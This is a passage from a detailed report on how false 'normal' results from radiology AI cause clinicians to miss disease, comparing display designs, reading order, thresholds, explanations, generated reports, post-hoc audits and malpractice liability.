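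That does not account for Bernstein and colleagues' findings. Their radiologists had recommended a CT for nearly all the cancers in question when reading unaided. The "Normal" label in their experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 0.11. If a radiologist was 95% sure of a cancer and had the average weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the label should have lowered that confidence only to about 88%, still far above any sensible threshold for a scan. Either the radiologists were much less sure than their recommendations suggest, or the label influenced them far more than the predictions influenced the average radiologist in the larger experiment.

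Differences between people probably account for some of this. Agarwal and colleagues found that the weights varied between radiologists, and that 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. A group can neglect the AI on average and still include a few people who follow it almost every time, as one radiologist did in Matsumoto and colleagues' experiment. The form of the advice may matter too, since a probability of 12% leaves a reader more room for doubt than the word "Normal".

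## Which displays and workflows reduce the effect, and which make it worse?

The most promising way to prevent AI-induced misses is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see any AI result, and to alert them only if they called the film clear and the AI flagged something. When the AI misses an abnormality, the clinician then sees nothing that could lead them to drop a correct diagnosis. But most of the evidence for this design comes from mammography and veterinary X-rays, and no published experiment appears to have compared displays on emergency chest films that the AI wrongly called clear. Boxes and heat maps seem to offer little protection.

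### A label, a score or a blank screen

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that a yes-or-no flag can sway readers even when they can see the score behind it. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from a real AI model. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and marked findings at 60% or higher with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

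The radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those that scored 55% to 59%. The AI's confidence was almost the same in both ranges, so the triangle probably caused most of the gap. The gap was smaller among radiologists who had answered before seeing the output (40% versus 25%).

Readers may therefore overlook a finding that scores just below the threshold, even when they can see the score. Showing scores without any flags might avoid this, but the experiment did not test that. A low score may also reassure readers by itself, as Taib and colleagues' mammography results suggested.

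Leaving the screen blank when the AI finds nothing does not solve the problem. In the 2004 mammography experiment and the Japanese experiment with simulated boxes, neither display had a "normal" label, yet some readers seemed to miss more of the disease that the software had not marked. Readers who know that the software marks abnormalities may treat an unmarked film as a negative result.

Some displays mark a negative result with a subtle indicator instead of a label or a blank screen. The pulmonary embolism tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied moved positive scans to the top of the radiologist's queue and gave them a bright orange alert with a heat map. Negative scans kept their place and got only a grey indicator. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive results, compared with 81% among those who hovered over very few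 or nearly half. These figures cover only alerts, so they cannot show whether the grey indicator made anyone check a scan less carefully.

#### Listing what the AI checked

A tool could print "Not detected: nodule, consolidation, pneumothorax, pleural effusion" instead of "No Finding Detected". This would take a few more seconds to read, but it would make it harder to mistake a negative result for those four findings for a normal film. It would not help with a pneumothorax that scored too low to be flagged, because the list would wrongly include it among the findings not detected.

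A long list could even make the result more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of a problem's possible causes. The more causes a diagram names, the less likely people are to think of one it omits. Similarly, a doctor who sees 124 negative findings may not think of a 125th. A short warning such as "ribs not assessed" would point out the omission, but none of the experiments described here tested such a list or warning.

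### Reading the film before seeing the AI result

Reading the film before seeing the AI result should stop a false "normal" label from anchoring the clinician's judgment, and Fogliato and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. The table compares their two groups. Rows marked with an asterisk cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| Outcome | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
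|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that readers reported | 7% | 8% |
| AI's false alarms that readers accepted* | 41% | 36% |
| Findings missed by the AI that readers also missed* | 27% | 25% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. But on findings the AI had missed, the order made almost no difference. The gap between 27% and 25%, with standard errors of 4 and 7 percentage points, is no evidence that answering first prevented misses.

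That may be because the AI's false negatives misled few of these readers. Those who answered before seeing the AI output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterward. They dropped 18 findings that the AI had not flagged, or about 2% of the roughly 770 such findings that the published percentages imply they had initially reported. Some of those 18 were presumably false alarms. They also added 47 findings that the AI had flagged, or about 10% of the flagged findings they had initially left out.

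These readers were unusually well protected against a false "normal" because they were specialists who typically spent more than two minutes on an image and had to answer separately for all 33 findings. An emergency doctor who spends ten seconds on a film and gives a single overall answer can more easily stop looking when the label is negative. Reading first might therefore prevent more misses in an emergency department than it did at Mars.

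The order also made more difference for findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they first gave their own answer. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests.

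#### What reading first costs

Reading first did not clearly slow the radiologists down. The median time per image was 152 seconds in one group and 139 in the other, and the means were almost identical. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of CT scans for lung nodules, found that showing the AI result after the first reading added an average of 78 seconds per case, while showing it alongside the scan saved 11. Neither difference was statistically significant. A chest film takes far less time to read than a CT scan, so reading first in an emergency department would probably add only seconds, plus the time needed to record an answer.

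A larger drawback of reading first is that readers may ignore the AI when it is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with disease, readers gained 122 correct diagnoses with AI and lost 20. If they revised their answers as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, they would gain about 30 and lose one. Reading first would prevent nearly all of the AI-induced misses, but the net gain would fall from 102 diagnoses to 29.

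Emergency physicians may be more willing to revise their answers. In Kim and colleagues' South Korean study, the physicians also had to record an answer before seeing the AI result, and their sensitivity still rose by about seven percentage points.

Clinicians can also change an answer after committing to it. Pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes abandoned correct judgements they had made alone two weeks earlier, though a doctor who recorded a pneumothorax 20 seconds ago may defend that answer more firmly than they did.

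#### Disagreeing without dropping the diagnosis

A reader who sees disease that the AI has not flagged can ask a colleague instead of choosing between their own answer and the AI's. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists could mark any finding for a second opinion. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI output from the start requested a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who gave their own answer first. Few radiologists used this option and the estimates are imprecise, but the result suggests that seeing the AI result early can prompt useful doubt as well as deference.

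Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI output from the start but asking radiologists to give a reason when they disagree with it on a critical finding. When the AI misses disease, this would add work for a reader who finds it but not for one who also misses it. It could also make disagreement feel riskier. That perceived risk may explain why radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study were slightly more willing to contradict AI results they believed would be deleted. A fairer rule would require clinicians to give a reason whenever they change their first answer.

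### Alerting clinicians only after they call a film clear

Germany's breast screening programme has used this approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women who had mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and each could choose a viewer with a commercial AI product, Vara MG. At least one of the two used that viewer for 260,739 of the women.

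The product rated each examination for suspicion. It tagged the least suspicious ones, more than half, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious, about 1.5%, it used what the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without AI marks. If the radiologist called them unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could keep or change the answer. The remaining examinations, about 40%, had neither a tag nor an alert.

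Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts, or one for every 117 women in the AI group. They accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist reading the same images might have found some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

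After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with similar recall rates. They chose which examinations to read with AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

Readers accepted the safety net's alerts far more readily than the veterinary radiologists accepted flags they had initially disagreed with. The safety net rarely interrupted readers, and it prompted them to look again at one marked area. In the veterinary experiment, readers had to compare 33 answers with the AI's, and most of the flags they had rejected probably seemed less important than a possible cancer.

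#### The films tagged "normal"

The "normal" tags in the same product were visible before the radiologist read the images, so they could cause the usual form of automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. The tag may have made them read faster, but tagged mammograms were presumably also easier to read. The researchers could not time radiologists who used the ordinary viewer, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

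Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may help through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias could lead radiologists to dismiss a cancer. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (13 per 100,000). They found 25 among 107,164 examinations in the control group (23 per 100,000), where the software had made the same assessment but neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer.

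If the AI group had matched the control group's rate, its radiologists would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. But the difference is barely statistically significant in a simple calculation, and the groups may have contained different kinds of patients. Among tagged examinations, radiologists also recalled more women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8), whereas automation bias should have lowered recalls. These figures justify investigating the tags further but don't prove that the tags caused misses. Even if the tags did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net led to 204 diagnoses.

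The display also led some radiologists to read all the tagged examinations first, using a separate list in the AI viewer designed for quick reading, and then switch to other software for the rest. A similar list in an emergency department might encourage doctors to rush through a batch of "normal" films, including any false negatives.

#### A safety net in an emergency department

An emergency version could use the alert without the "normal" tag. The doctor would first record "clear" or "abnormal", and an alert would appear only if the doctor chose "clear" and the AI had detected a target finding. If the AI missed a pneumothorax that the doctor had found, the doctor would see nothing to contradict the diagnosis.

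False alerts could be a serious problem. Suppose the doctor has a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88%, the AI has 87% and 89%, and their errors are independent. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the doctor would see about 99 alerts, and only three would be correct. A threshold that raised the AI's specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts from 96 to nine, but it would also remove some correct ones. The German product's safety net used a separate model that the developers had optimised for high specificity.

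The absence of an alert could still reassure a doctor who had missed the pneumothorax, and doctors might do the first reading less carefully if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. The German study measured neither effect.

### Changing the threshold

A lower threshold for flagging a film exposes fewer patients to a false "normal" but produces more false alarms. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (2024), a tool flagged 62 of 64 abnormal chest films but correctly cleared 346 of 458 normal ones, a specificity of about 76%. Nipple shadows caused some of the false alarms. The paper also describes a Danish study of a similar tool with a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of 28%. The 2026 tool described earlier had a similar trade-off, with a specificity of 63.9%.

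The extra false alarms may do little to make a negative result more trustworthy. The negative likelihood ratio is about 0.04 for the 2024 tool and 0.03 from the Danish figures. If a clinician thought an abnormality was 20% likely, a negative result would lower that to 1.0% using the 2024 tool's ratio and 0.8% using the Danish one. But on 458 normal films, the 2024 tool raised 112 false alarms, and a tool with the Danish specificity would raise about 330. This comparison is rough because the studies had different patients.

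Readers' behaviour could also change with the threshold. If the AI misses 65 cases of disease per 1,000 instead of 130, it should cause half as many misses, provided that readers drop the same share of their correct diagnoses. They may drop a larger share if they know that the tool rarely misses disease, but that share would have to double to cancel the benefit entirely.

Readers may not filter out all of an AI's false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, final accuracy was 80.8% when AI gave the first opinion and 85.0% when a human did, because the AI's threshold produced so many false alarms.

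Fogliato and colleagues suggest setting a different threshold for each finding. A chest tool could use a low threshold for pneumothorax, which can become an emergency within minutes, and a higher one for small nodules. None of these studies showed readers the same films at two thresholds, so the effect on AI-induced misses can only be estimated by calculation.

### Warning that the AI is unsure

A tool could withhold results that are likely to be wrong, but a missing result can also mislead clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the 2025 experiment described earlier, in which clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI's prediction was probably wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw the prediction. When the program instead displayed a message that the model deferred to them, their error rates imply an accuracy of about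 58%.

Withholding the predictions therefore removed most of the overall harm, but not the rise in missed treatment described earlier. Before starting, clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction was not a negative result. Many seem to have treated it as one anyway, and the rise in missed treatment was greatest among those who had never used AI in their practice. The program also still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible diagnoses, which may have made the missing one look less important.

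The test also favored the software, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real program has to estimate when it might be wrong, and it will fail to withhold some confident errors. A better warning might tell the doctor what to do, such as "AI result unreliable on this film: check for pneumothorax", but none of these studies tested this wording. Under Agarwal and colleagues' proposal, each case goes either to the AI or to a human, so no clinician has to interpret a withheld result.

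*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer mammography system that labels each AI result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative, or uncertain. When a result is uncertain, radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented the research at the 2026 RSNA conference.

Sensitivity was 95% with the three zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance, though a summary of the same report gives 93% for the three zones. The negative predictive value rose from 66.4% without assistance to 94.6% with the three zones. Specificity and overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, did not differ significantly.

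Sensitivity rarely rises by more than 30 points without a clear improvement in overall accuracy. One possible explanation is that the study was too small to detect a fall in specificity. Based on the predictive value, about a third of the cases that readers cleared without assistance had cancer, so the set must have contained far more disease than ordinary screening does. Bahl said that the system needs larger reader studies.

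The results do not show what happens when the system puts a cancer in the reliable-negative zone. Readers have more reason to trust that label than an ordinary "normal", so each error there could do more harm, even if errors are rarer. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the uncertain zone also needs testing, because some readers may take "uncertain" to mean "probably normal".

### Why explanations do little for a negative result

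A heat map shows which parts of an image raised the AI's score. If the AI finds nothing, no area has raised the score enough to mark, so the map is blank even over a pneumothorax the AI missed. The doctor still has to search the whole film.

An AI tool could mark the highest-scoring area of the X-ray even when its score is below the threshold for reporting an abnormality. This would give the doctor somewhere to start, but the disease might be elsewhere, and a low score beside the mark could be falsely reassuring.

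#### Two kinds of explanation on chest films

Explanations can make wrong advice easier to accept even when there is something to mark. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 US physicians eight chest films with short clinical histories. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. They looked at each film before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on about two of the eight.

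Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the area that supported the advice. Others saw a global explanation, a typical film of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a comparison film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box helped more than the comparison film when the advice was correct, but neither protected physicians from wrong advice. The small difference between 23.6% and 26.1% could easily be chance. Physicians spent about four seconds less considering advice with a box and accepted it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better or worse than a plain label. It also had no group without AI, so some of the errors might have happened anyway.

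One of the wrong diagnoses was a false "normal" for a film showing a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Only ten of the 48 physicians who received it (21%) gave the right diagnosis, compared with 149 of the 170 (88%) who received correct advice. Accuracy with wrong advice in general was similar, at 25%. This is only one film, and the condition is seldom an emergency, but it is rare evidence from a group that included emergency physicians reading chest radiographs. The cases and advice came from Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, so some participants in that experiment probably saw the same false "normal".

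Looking at the film first did not prevent these errors. The physicians did not have to record a diagnosis before the advice appeared, so they could accept it without changing an answer. This may be why they were easier to mislead than Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, who had recorded an answer first, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

#### Explanations of a biased AI

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in an earlier study, published in December 2023 and reported by AuntMinnieEurope. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged the likely causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest radiographs. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models so they made systematic errors, and gave some clinicians image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

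| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations recovered only 2.2 of those points, which could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased, so they may not have known what to look for in the explanations. The published summary combines missed disease and false alarms, so we can't tell from it how explanations affected either one.

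Results from brain imaging are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

Readers did better with marks on the image in two experiments described earlier. But Gaube and colleagues showed arrows only with correct advice, and Bernstein and colleagues always tested boxes last.

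### Does a fluent report persuade more than a label?

Newer AI models can write a full report, with sentences such as "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. No acute abnormality." This wording sounds more like a radiologist's than "No Finding Detected" does. It is also broader, because "no acute abnormality" seems to rule out every acute condition, including those the model rarely saw in training.

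In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (2023), Huang, Neill and colleagues found that emergency physicians liked AI-written reports. Six physicians at Northwestern in Illinois rated reports on 500 emergency chest films from 2022 and early 2023. Each film had one report from an in-house radiologist, one from a remote radiology service and one from a real AI model. The physicians could see the film but did not know who or what had written each report.

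On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 3.34 for in-house radiologists, 3.22 for the AI and 2.74 for the remote service. The remote reports tended to be short, and the shortest consisted only of the word "normal". Physicians often complained that the remote reports omitted relevant negative findings, which the AI included because it had learned from the hospital's standard report format.

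Yet the remote radiologists identified 91.5% of the 164 abnormal films (missing about 14), while the AI identified 84.8% (missing about 25). The comparison may favour the remote service, because the in-house radiologists whose reports defined "abnormal" had seen its reports first. Still, the physicians rated the AI higher even though it apparently missed more. They may trust a report more than its accuracy justifies when it looks complete.

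The AI in that study is several years old, but newer tools still miss disease. The tool Damar and Yaman studied, which marked findings but did not write reports, missed 9% of pneumothoraces.

The Northwestern study did not test whether a wrong report made physicians miss anything. Of the 52 serious AI errors that the physicians explained in comments, 42 were missed findings, so they could evidently spot some omissions when their task was to judge the report. They might be less critical when they are in a hurry and using the report to treat a patient.

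#### When the explanation is a page of reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of AI-written advice affects how readily radiologists follow it. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images and a short history. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

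| Format | Average length | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 63 words | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 209 words | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the list as with the step-by-step reasoning. The two were about equally long, so length alone does not explain how persuasive the advice was. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options discourages people from considering others.

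They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief answer. The step-by-step version was also right on 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the brief answer, which may explain part of its advantage. With only 20 cases, each format gave very few wrong diagnoses, so one unusually convincing error could have changed the results.

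None of the cases used chest radiographs, and the advice named a disease rather than reporting a normal image. A negative chest report may resemble the five-item list, because it names several conditions and gives no reason to look for others. It also lacks reasoning that a radiologist could check. A sentence such as "The lung edges are sharp and there is no visible pleural line" describes what the model should have found, but a language model can write it even when the film shows a pneumothorax.

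A draft report may also save so much work that clinicians check less, as the novices in Khoobi and colleagues' study may have done. Showing the generated report only after the doctor has recorded a reading might be safer, but testing this would require an experiment that includes false "no acute abnormality" reports.

### Comparing the choices

| Design choice | Likely effect on AI-induced misses | Main cost | Evidence and use of false AI negatives |
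|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only after a "clear" reading | Should reduce them | Recording an answer; false alerts | Moderate evidence from mammography that it finds missed disease, but no direct test of AI-induced misses |
| Reading first, then the full AI result | Probably reduces them | Readers may ignore correct advice | Weak: 19 veterinary radiologists; few false negatives, with no clear benefit on those |
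| Bare "normal" label | Increases them | Faster reading may be less complete | Moderate: tested with false negatives on chest films, but with few readers |
| No mark or message | Does not reliably prevent them | Readers can take silence as reassurance | Weak to moderate: tested with false negatives in mammography and on a few chest films |
| List of findings checked | Unknown | Slightly longer to read; may seem complete | Reasoning only |
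| Score beside a flag | Unlikely to remove the flag's influence | Low scores may reassure | Weak: veterinary X-rays, with no test of a score alone |
| Lower threshold | Fewer AI errors to cause them | More false alarms | Good evidence on AI accuracy, but no comparison of readers' behaviour |
| Withholding doubtful results | May not prevent missed disease | Readers may take a missing result as negative | Moderate: 259 clinicians with full cases, including wrong negatives |
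| Three zones of reliability | Unknown | False reassurance in the "reliable" zone | Preliminary: mammography, with no separate results for false negatives |
| Boxes, heat maps and comparison films | Little or no reduction | Faster acceptance of wrong advice | Moderate for wrong advice on chest films, but only one film with a false "normal" |
| Generated report | Unknown, possibly an increase | May seem more complete than it is | Weak: physicians' ratings and a trial on CT and MRI, with no test of false normal reports |

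## What can catch a miss after the clinician has agreed with the AI?

Suppose a young man comes in at night with chest pain, the doctor and the AI both miss a small pneumothorax on his film, and the doctor sends him home. An alert during the reading would not have helped him, because the AI had found nothing to flag. He now depends on the radiologist's formal report. The radiologist has to see the pneumothorax, emergency staff have to notice that the report contradicts the doctor's reading, and someone has to reach him and persuade him to come back. If the hospital later audits old films, it will probably be too late to help him, but the audit can show how often such misses happen.

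### How often a report leads to a recall

In *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, emergency physicians read 16,111 radiographs between January 2012 and January 2015 without immediate help from a radiologist. Radiologists later disagreed with 1,044 of the readings (6.5%). About three-quarters of these disagreements were too minor to need action, and another 22% needed only a phone call, for example to the patient or a pharmacy. Twenty patients had to return to the department, about one for every 800 radiographs. The two most serious disagreements both involved small pneumothoraces.

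These figures cover radiographs of all body parts, so the rates for chest films alone may differ. They also measure disagreement rather than error, so if the physician and the radiologist both missed a pneumothorax, the film counted among the 93.5% on which they agreed.

A hospital whose discrepancy rate falls after it introduces AI cannot tell why from the rate alone. The rate should fall if AI helps emergency doctors find disease they used to miss, but it will also fall if the doctor and the radiologist both start accepting the AI's false negatives.

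Corrections often arrive after the patient has left. In *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013), emergency physicians at a Toronto teaching hospital flagged 28 important errors in trainee radiologists' provisional reports on 18,185 images over six months. Senior radiologists corrected the errors after a median of 4.8 hours, and 19 of the 28 patients had already left. Most often the errors were on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, so the study is more useful for estimating the delay than the number of errors on chest films.

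How much the delay matters depends on the disease. In England, the provisional median time to report a chest film is two days. That is soon enough for a lung nodule, but a pneumothorax could get worse in that time.

### From the report to the patient

Radiologists miss disease too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review, cites an average error rate of 3% to 5% in daily work and 30% in retrospective studies. The rates probably differ because most everyday images are normal, while retrospective studies tend to concentrate on disease. The higher rate is therefore more relevant to a patient whose film shows an abnormality. In a 1981 study listed in the review, the false-negative rate was 40% on earlier chest films of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, even though the lesions were visible.

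The radiologist's report is a weaker check if the radiologist sees the same AI result as the emergency doctor. Suppose 100 patients go home with disease that the doctor and the AI both missed, and a radiologist without AI would find it in 60 of them. If seeing the AI's "No Finding Detected" made the radiologist miss 18% to 31% of those 60, as false labels did in Bernstein and colleagues' lung cancer experiment, the radiologist would find only 41 to 49. Radiologists might keep some of these diagnoses if they recorded their own reading before opening the AI result.

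The AI can also delay the radiologist's report on films it doesn't flag, because flagged films move to the front of the queue. Suppose every film waits 24 hours without the AI, and the AI flags 30% of them, cutting their wait to six hours. If the number of films and radiologists stays the same, the average wait for the other 70% rises to (24 − 0.3 × 6) / 0.7, or about 32 hours. The AI didn't flag the young man's missed pneumothorax, so his report would arrive about eight hours later on average.

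A correct report helps only if someone acts on it. If the emergency doctor never wrote down a reading, staff have nothing to compare the report with. Aydin and colleagues recommend a closed-loop alert system for life-threatening findings and warn that mistakes and delays in communication can lead to the wrong care. Ideally, each alert would stay open until a named person confirms receiving it.

Even if a later review catches the miss, the patient may not come back. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* describes 759 adults whom a large teaching hospital recalled between January 2013 and January 2021, after senior radiologists changed trainees' CT or MRI reports. Some refused to return to the emergency department and went to an outpatient clinic instead. The researchers lost track of 73 (about 10%).

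Losses at each step add up. If, for illustration, the radiologist finds 60% of the shared misses, staff act on 95% of those reports, and they reach 90% of the patients, only 51% of the patients learn of the mistake. For nearly all of them to learn of it, the radiologist would have to find far more than 60% of the shared misses.

### Why an audit of disagreements can look reassuring

A hospital can easily audit the films on which people disagreed with the AI or with each other, because those disagreements are already in its records. But such an audit leaves out any film that the AI, the emergency doctor and the radiologist all wrongly called clear.

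Suppose 500 of 10,000 films show a target finding, and the AI detects 435 and misses 65. The emergency doctors find 20 of the 65, and the radiologists find another 20. The audit therefore includes 40 AI false negatives but not the other 25, which nobody found. From the known cases, the hospital would calculate the AI's sensitivity as 435 / 475, or 91.6%, when it is 87%.

If the radiologists relied on the AI so heavily that they found none of the 45 cases the doctors missed, the audit would count only 20 false negatives. The AI's apparent sensitivity would rise to 435 / 455, or 95.6%, even though patients would be worse off.

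### Re-reading films that everyone called clear

To find abnormalities that both the clinician and the AI missed, the hospital has to get an auditor to re-read a random sample of AI-negative films, including those where the clinician agreed with the AI. The auditor should not see the AI result, the original report or what happened to the patient afterwards.

That last condition matters because disease is much easier to see in hindsight. In a 1993 mammography study listed in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of earlier mammograms from women who later had breast cancer when they read the images blind, but in 75% when they knew about the diagnosis. An auditor who knows that a patient came back with a collapsed lung could similarly blame a doctor for missing a line that few readers would have noticed.

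The sample has to be fairly large. In the example above, if the AI's specificity is 89%, it returns about 8,520 negative results, 65 of them false. A random sample of 1,000 negative results would include about eight false negatives, of which about three would be shared misses. The auditor would probably miss some of those too. As a rule of thumb, even if a perfect reader finds no misses in n films, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 films.

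However, the work is manageable. In Shin and colleagues' study, radiologists working without AI took an average of 13 seconds to read and report a film on which the AI had found nothing. At that speed, 1,000 films would take less than four hours. A careful audit at one minute per film would take about 17 hours.

A hospital can find more misses for the same effort by re-reading a larger share of the films that scored just below the AI's threshold, but it then has to adjust its estimate of total misses for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,520 AI-negative films scored just below the threshold. The auditor re-reads 500 of these and finds ten misses, then re-reads 500 of the other 7,520 and finds two. The ten represent about 20 misses, because the auditor read half of that group. The two represent about 30, because the auditor read only one in 15. The estimated total is therefore about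 50 misses, with about 30 of them among the lower-scoring films.

Re-reading cannot find disease that is invisible on the film or that the auditor also overlooks. The hospital should therefore check whether patients with AI-negative films later had a CT scan, a return visit or a new diagnosis. A few days of follow-up may be enough to find a missed pneumothorax, but a lung cancer can take a year or more to be diagnosed. These records are incomplete because doctors order fewer scans for patients whose films looked clear, and some patients go to other hospitals. A disease found months later may also not have been present when the film was taken.

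The hospital also needs to keep the AI's output, the software version, the threshold, the doctor's first reading and the time the doctor opened the AI result. Without these records, auditors can count the misses but have little evidence of whether the AI contributed to them.

### Is agreeing with the AI safer in court?

Doctors may also consider how a mistake would look in a lawsuit. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and, in the other, a chest abnormality in a patient who died after treatment was delayed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions,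 which differed in what the AI had found and what jurors knew about its errors.

Brown University gives these figures for the brain bleed:

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | Nearly 75% |

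The clearest effect was that jurors were harsher when the AI had found what the clinician missed. When the AI had missed it too, jurors were only slightly less likely to side with the plaintiff than when there was no AI. The difference was six percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 260 people per version. Half of the jurors still sided with the plaintiff when both had missed it, so the AI's miss was far from a safe defence.

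Based on these figures, doctors have a strong legal reason to take an AI's positive results seriously, but only a weak one to accept its negative results. A doctor who rejects a false "normal" and finds the pneumothorax has no missed diagnosis to defend. The experiment did not cover the risk that a doctor distrusts a correct negative and orders an unnecessary scan. Doctors may still feel safer agreeing with the AI, as Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey suggested.

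Telling jurors the AI's error rate made a larger difference. When both the AI and the doctor had missed the finding, jurors heard the false omission rate, which is the share of negative results that are wrong (1 minus the negative predictive value). Bernstein thinks hearing the rate reminded people that AI makes mistakes. But a low rate could also make relying on the AI seem reasonable, even when the rate is low only because the disease is rare. For example, a jury that heard only ChestView's false omission rate of 0.3% for pneumothorax in Alicante might be too forgiving of a doctor who relied on it.

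A follow-up experiment suggests that reading the image before seeing the AI result may offer some legal protection. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, 75% found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI has also missed the finding, as with a false "normal".

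Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, in which doctors who followed AI advice seemed less exposed to lawsuits than many might expect. But that advice was about treatment, not whether an image showed an abnormality.

All of these results come from people judging invented cases. Real trials include expert witnesses, and in many countries a judge decides negligence claims without a jury. Jurors might also expect less of an emergency doctor reading a film at night than of a radiologist.

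### What the rules ask of hospitals

#### The European Union

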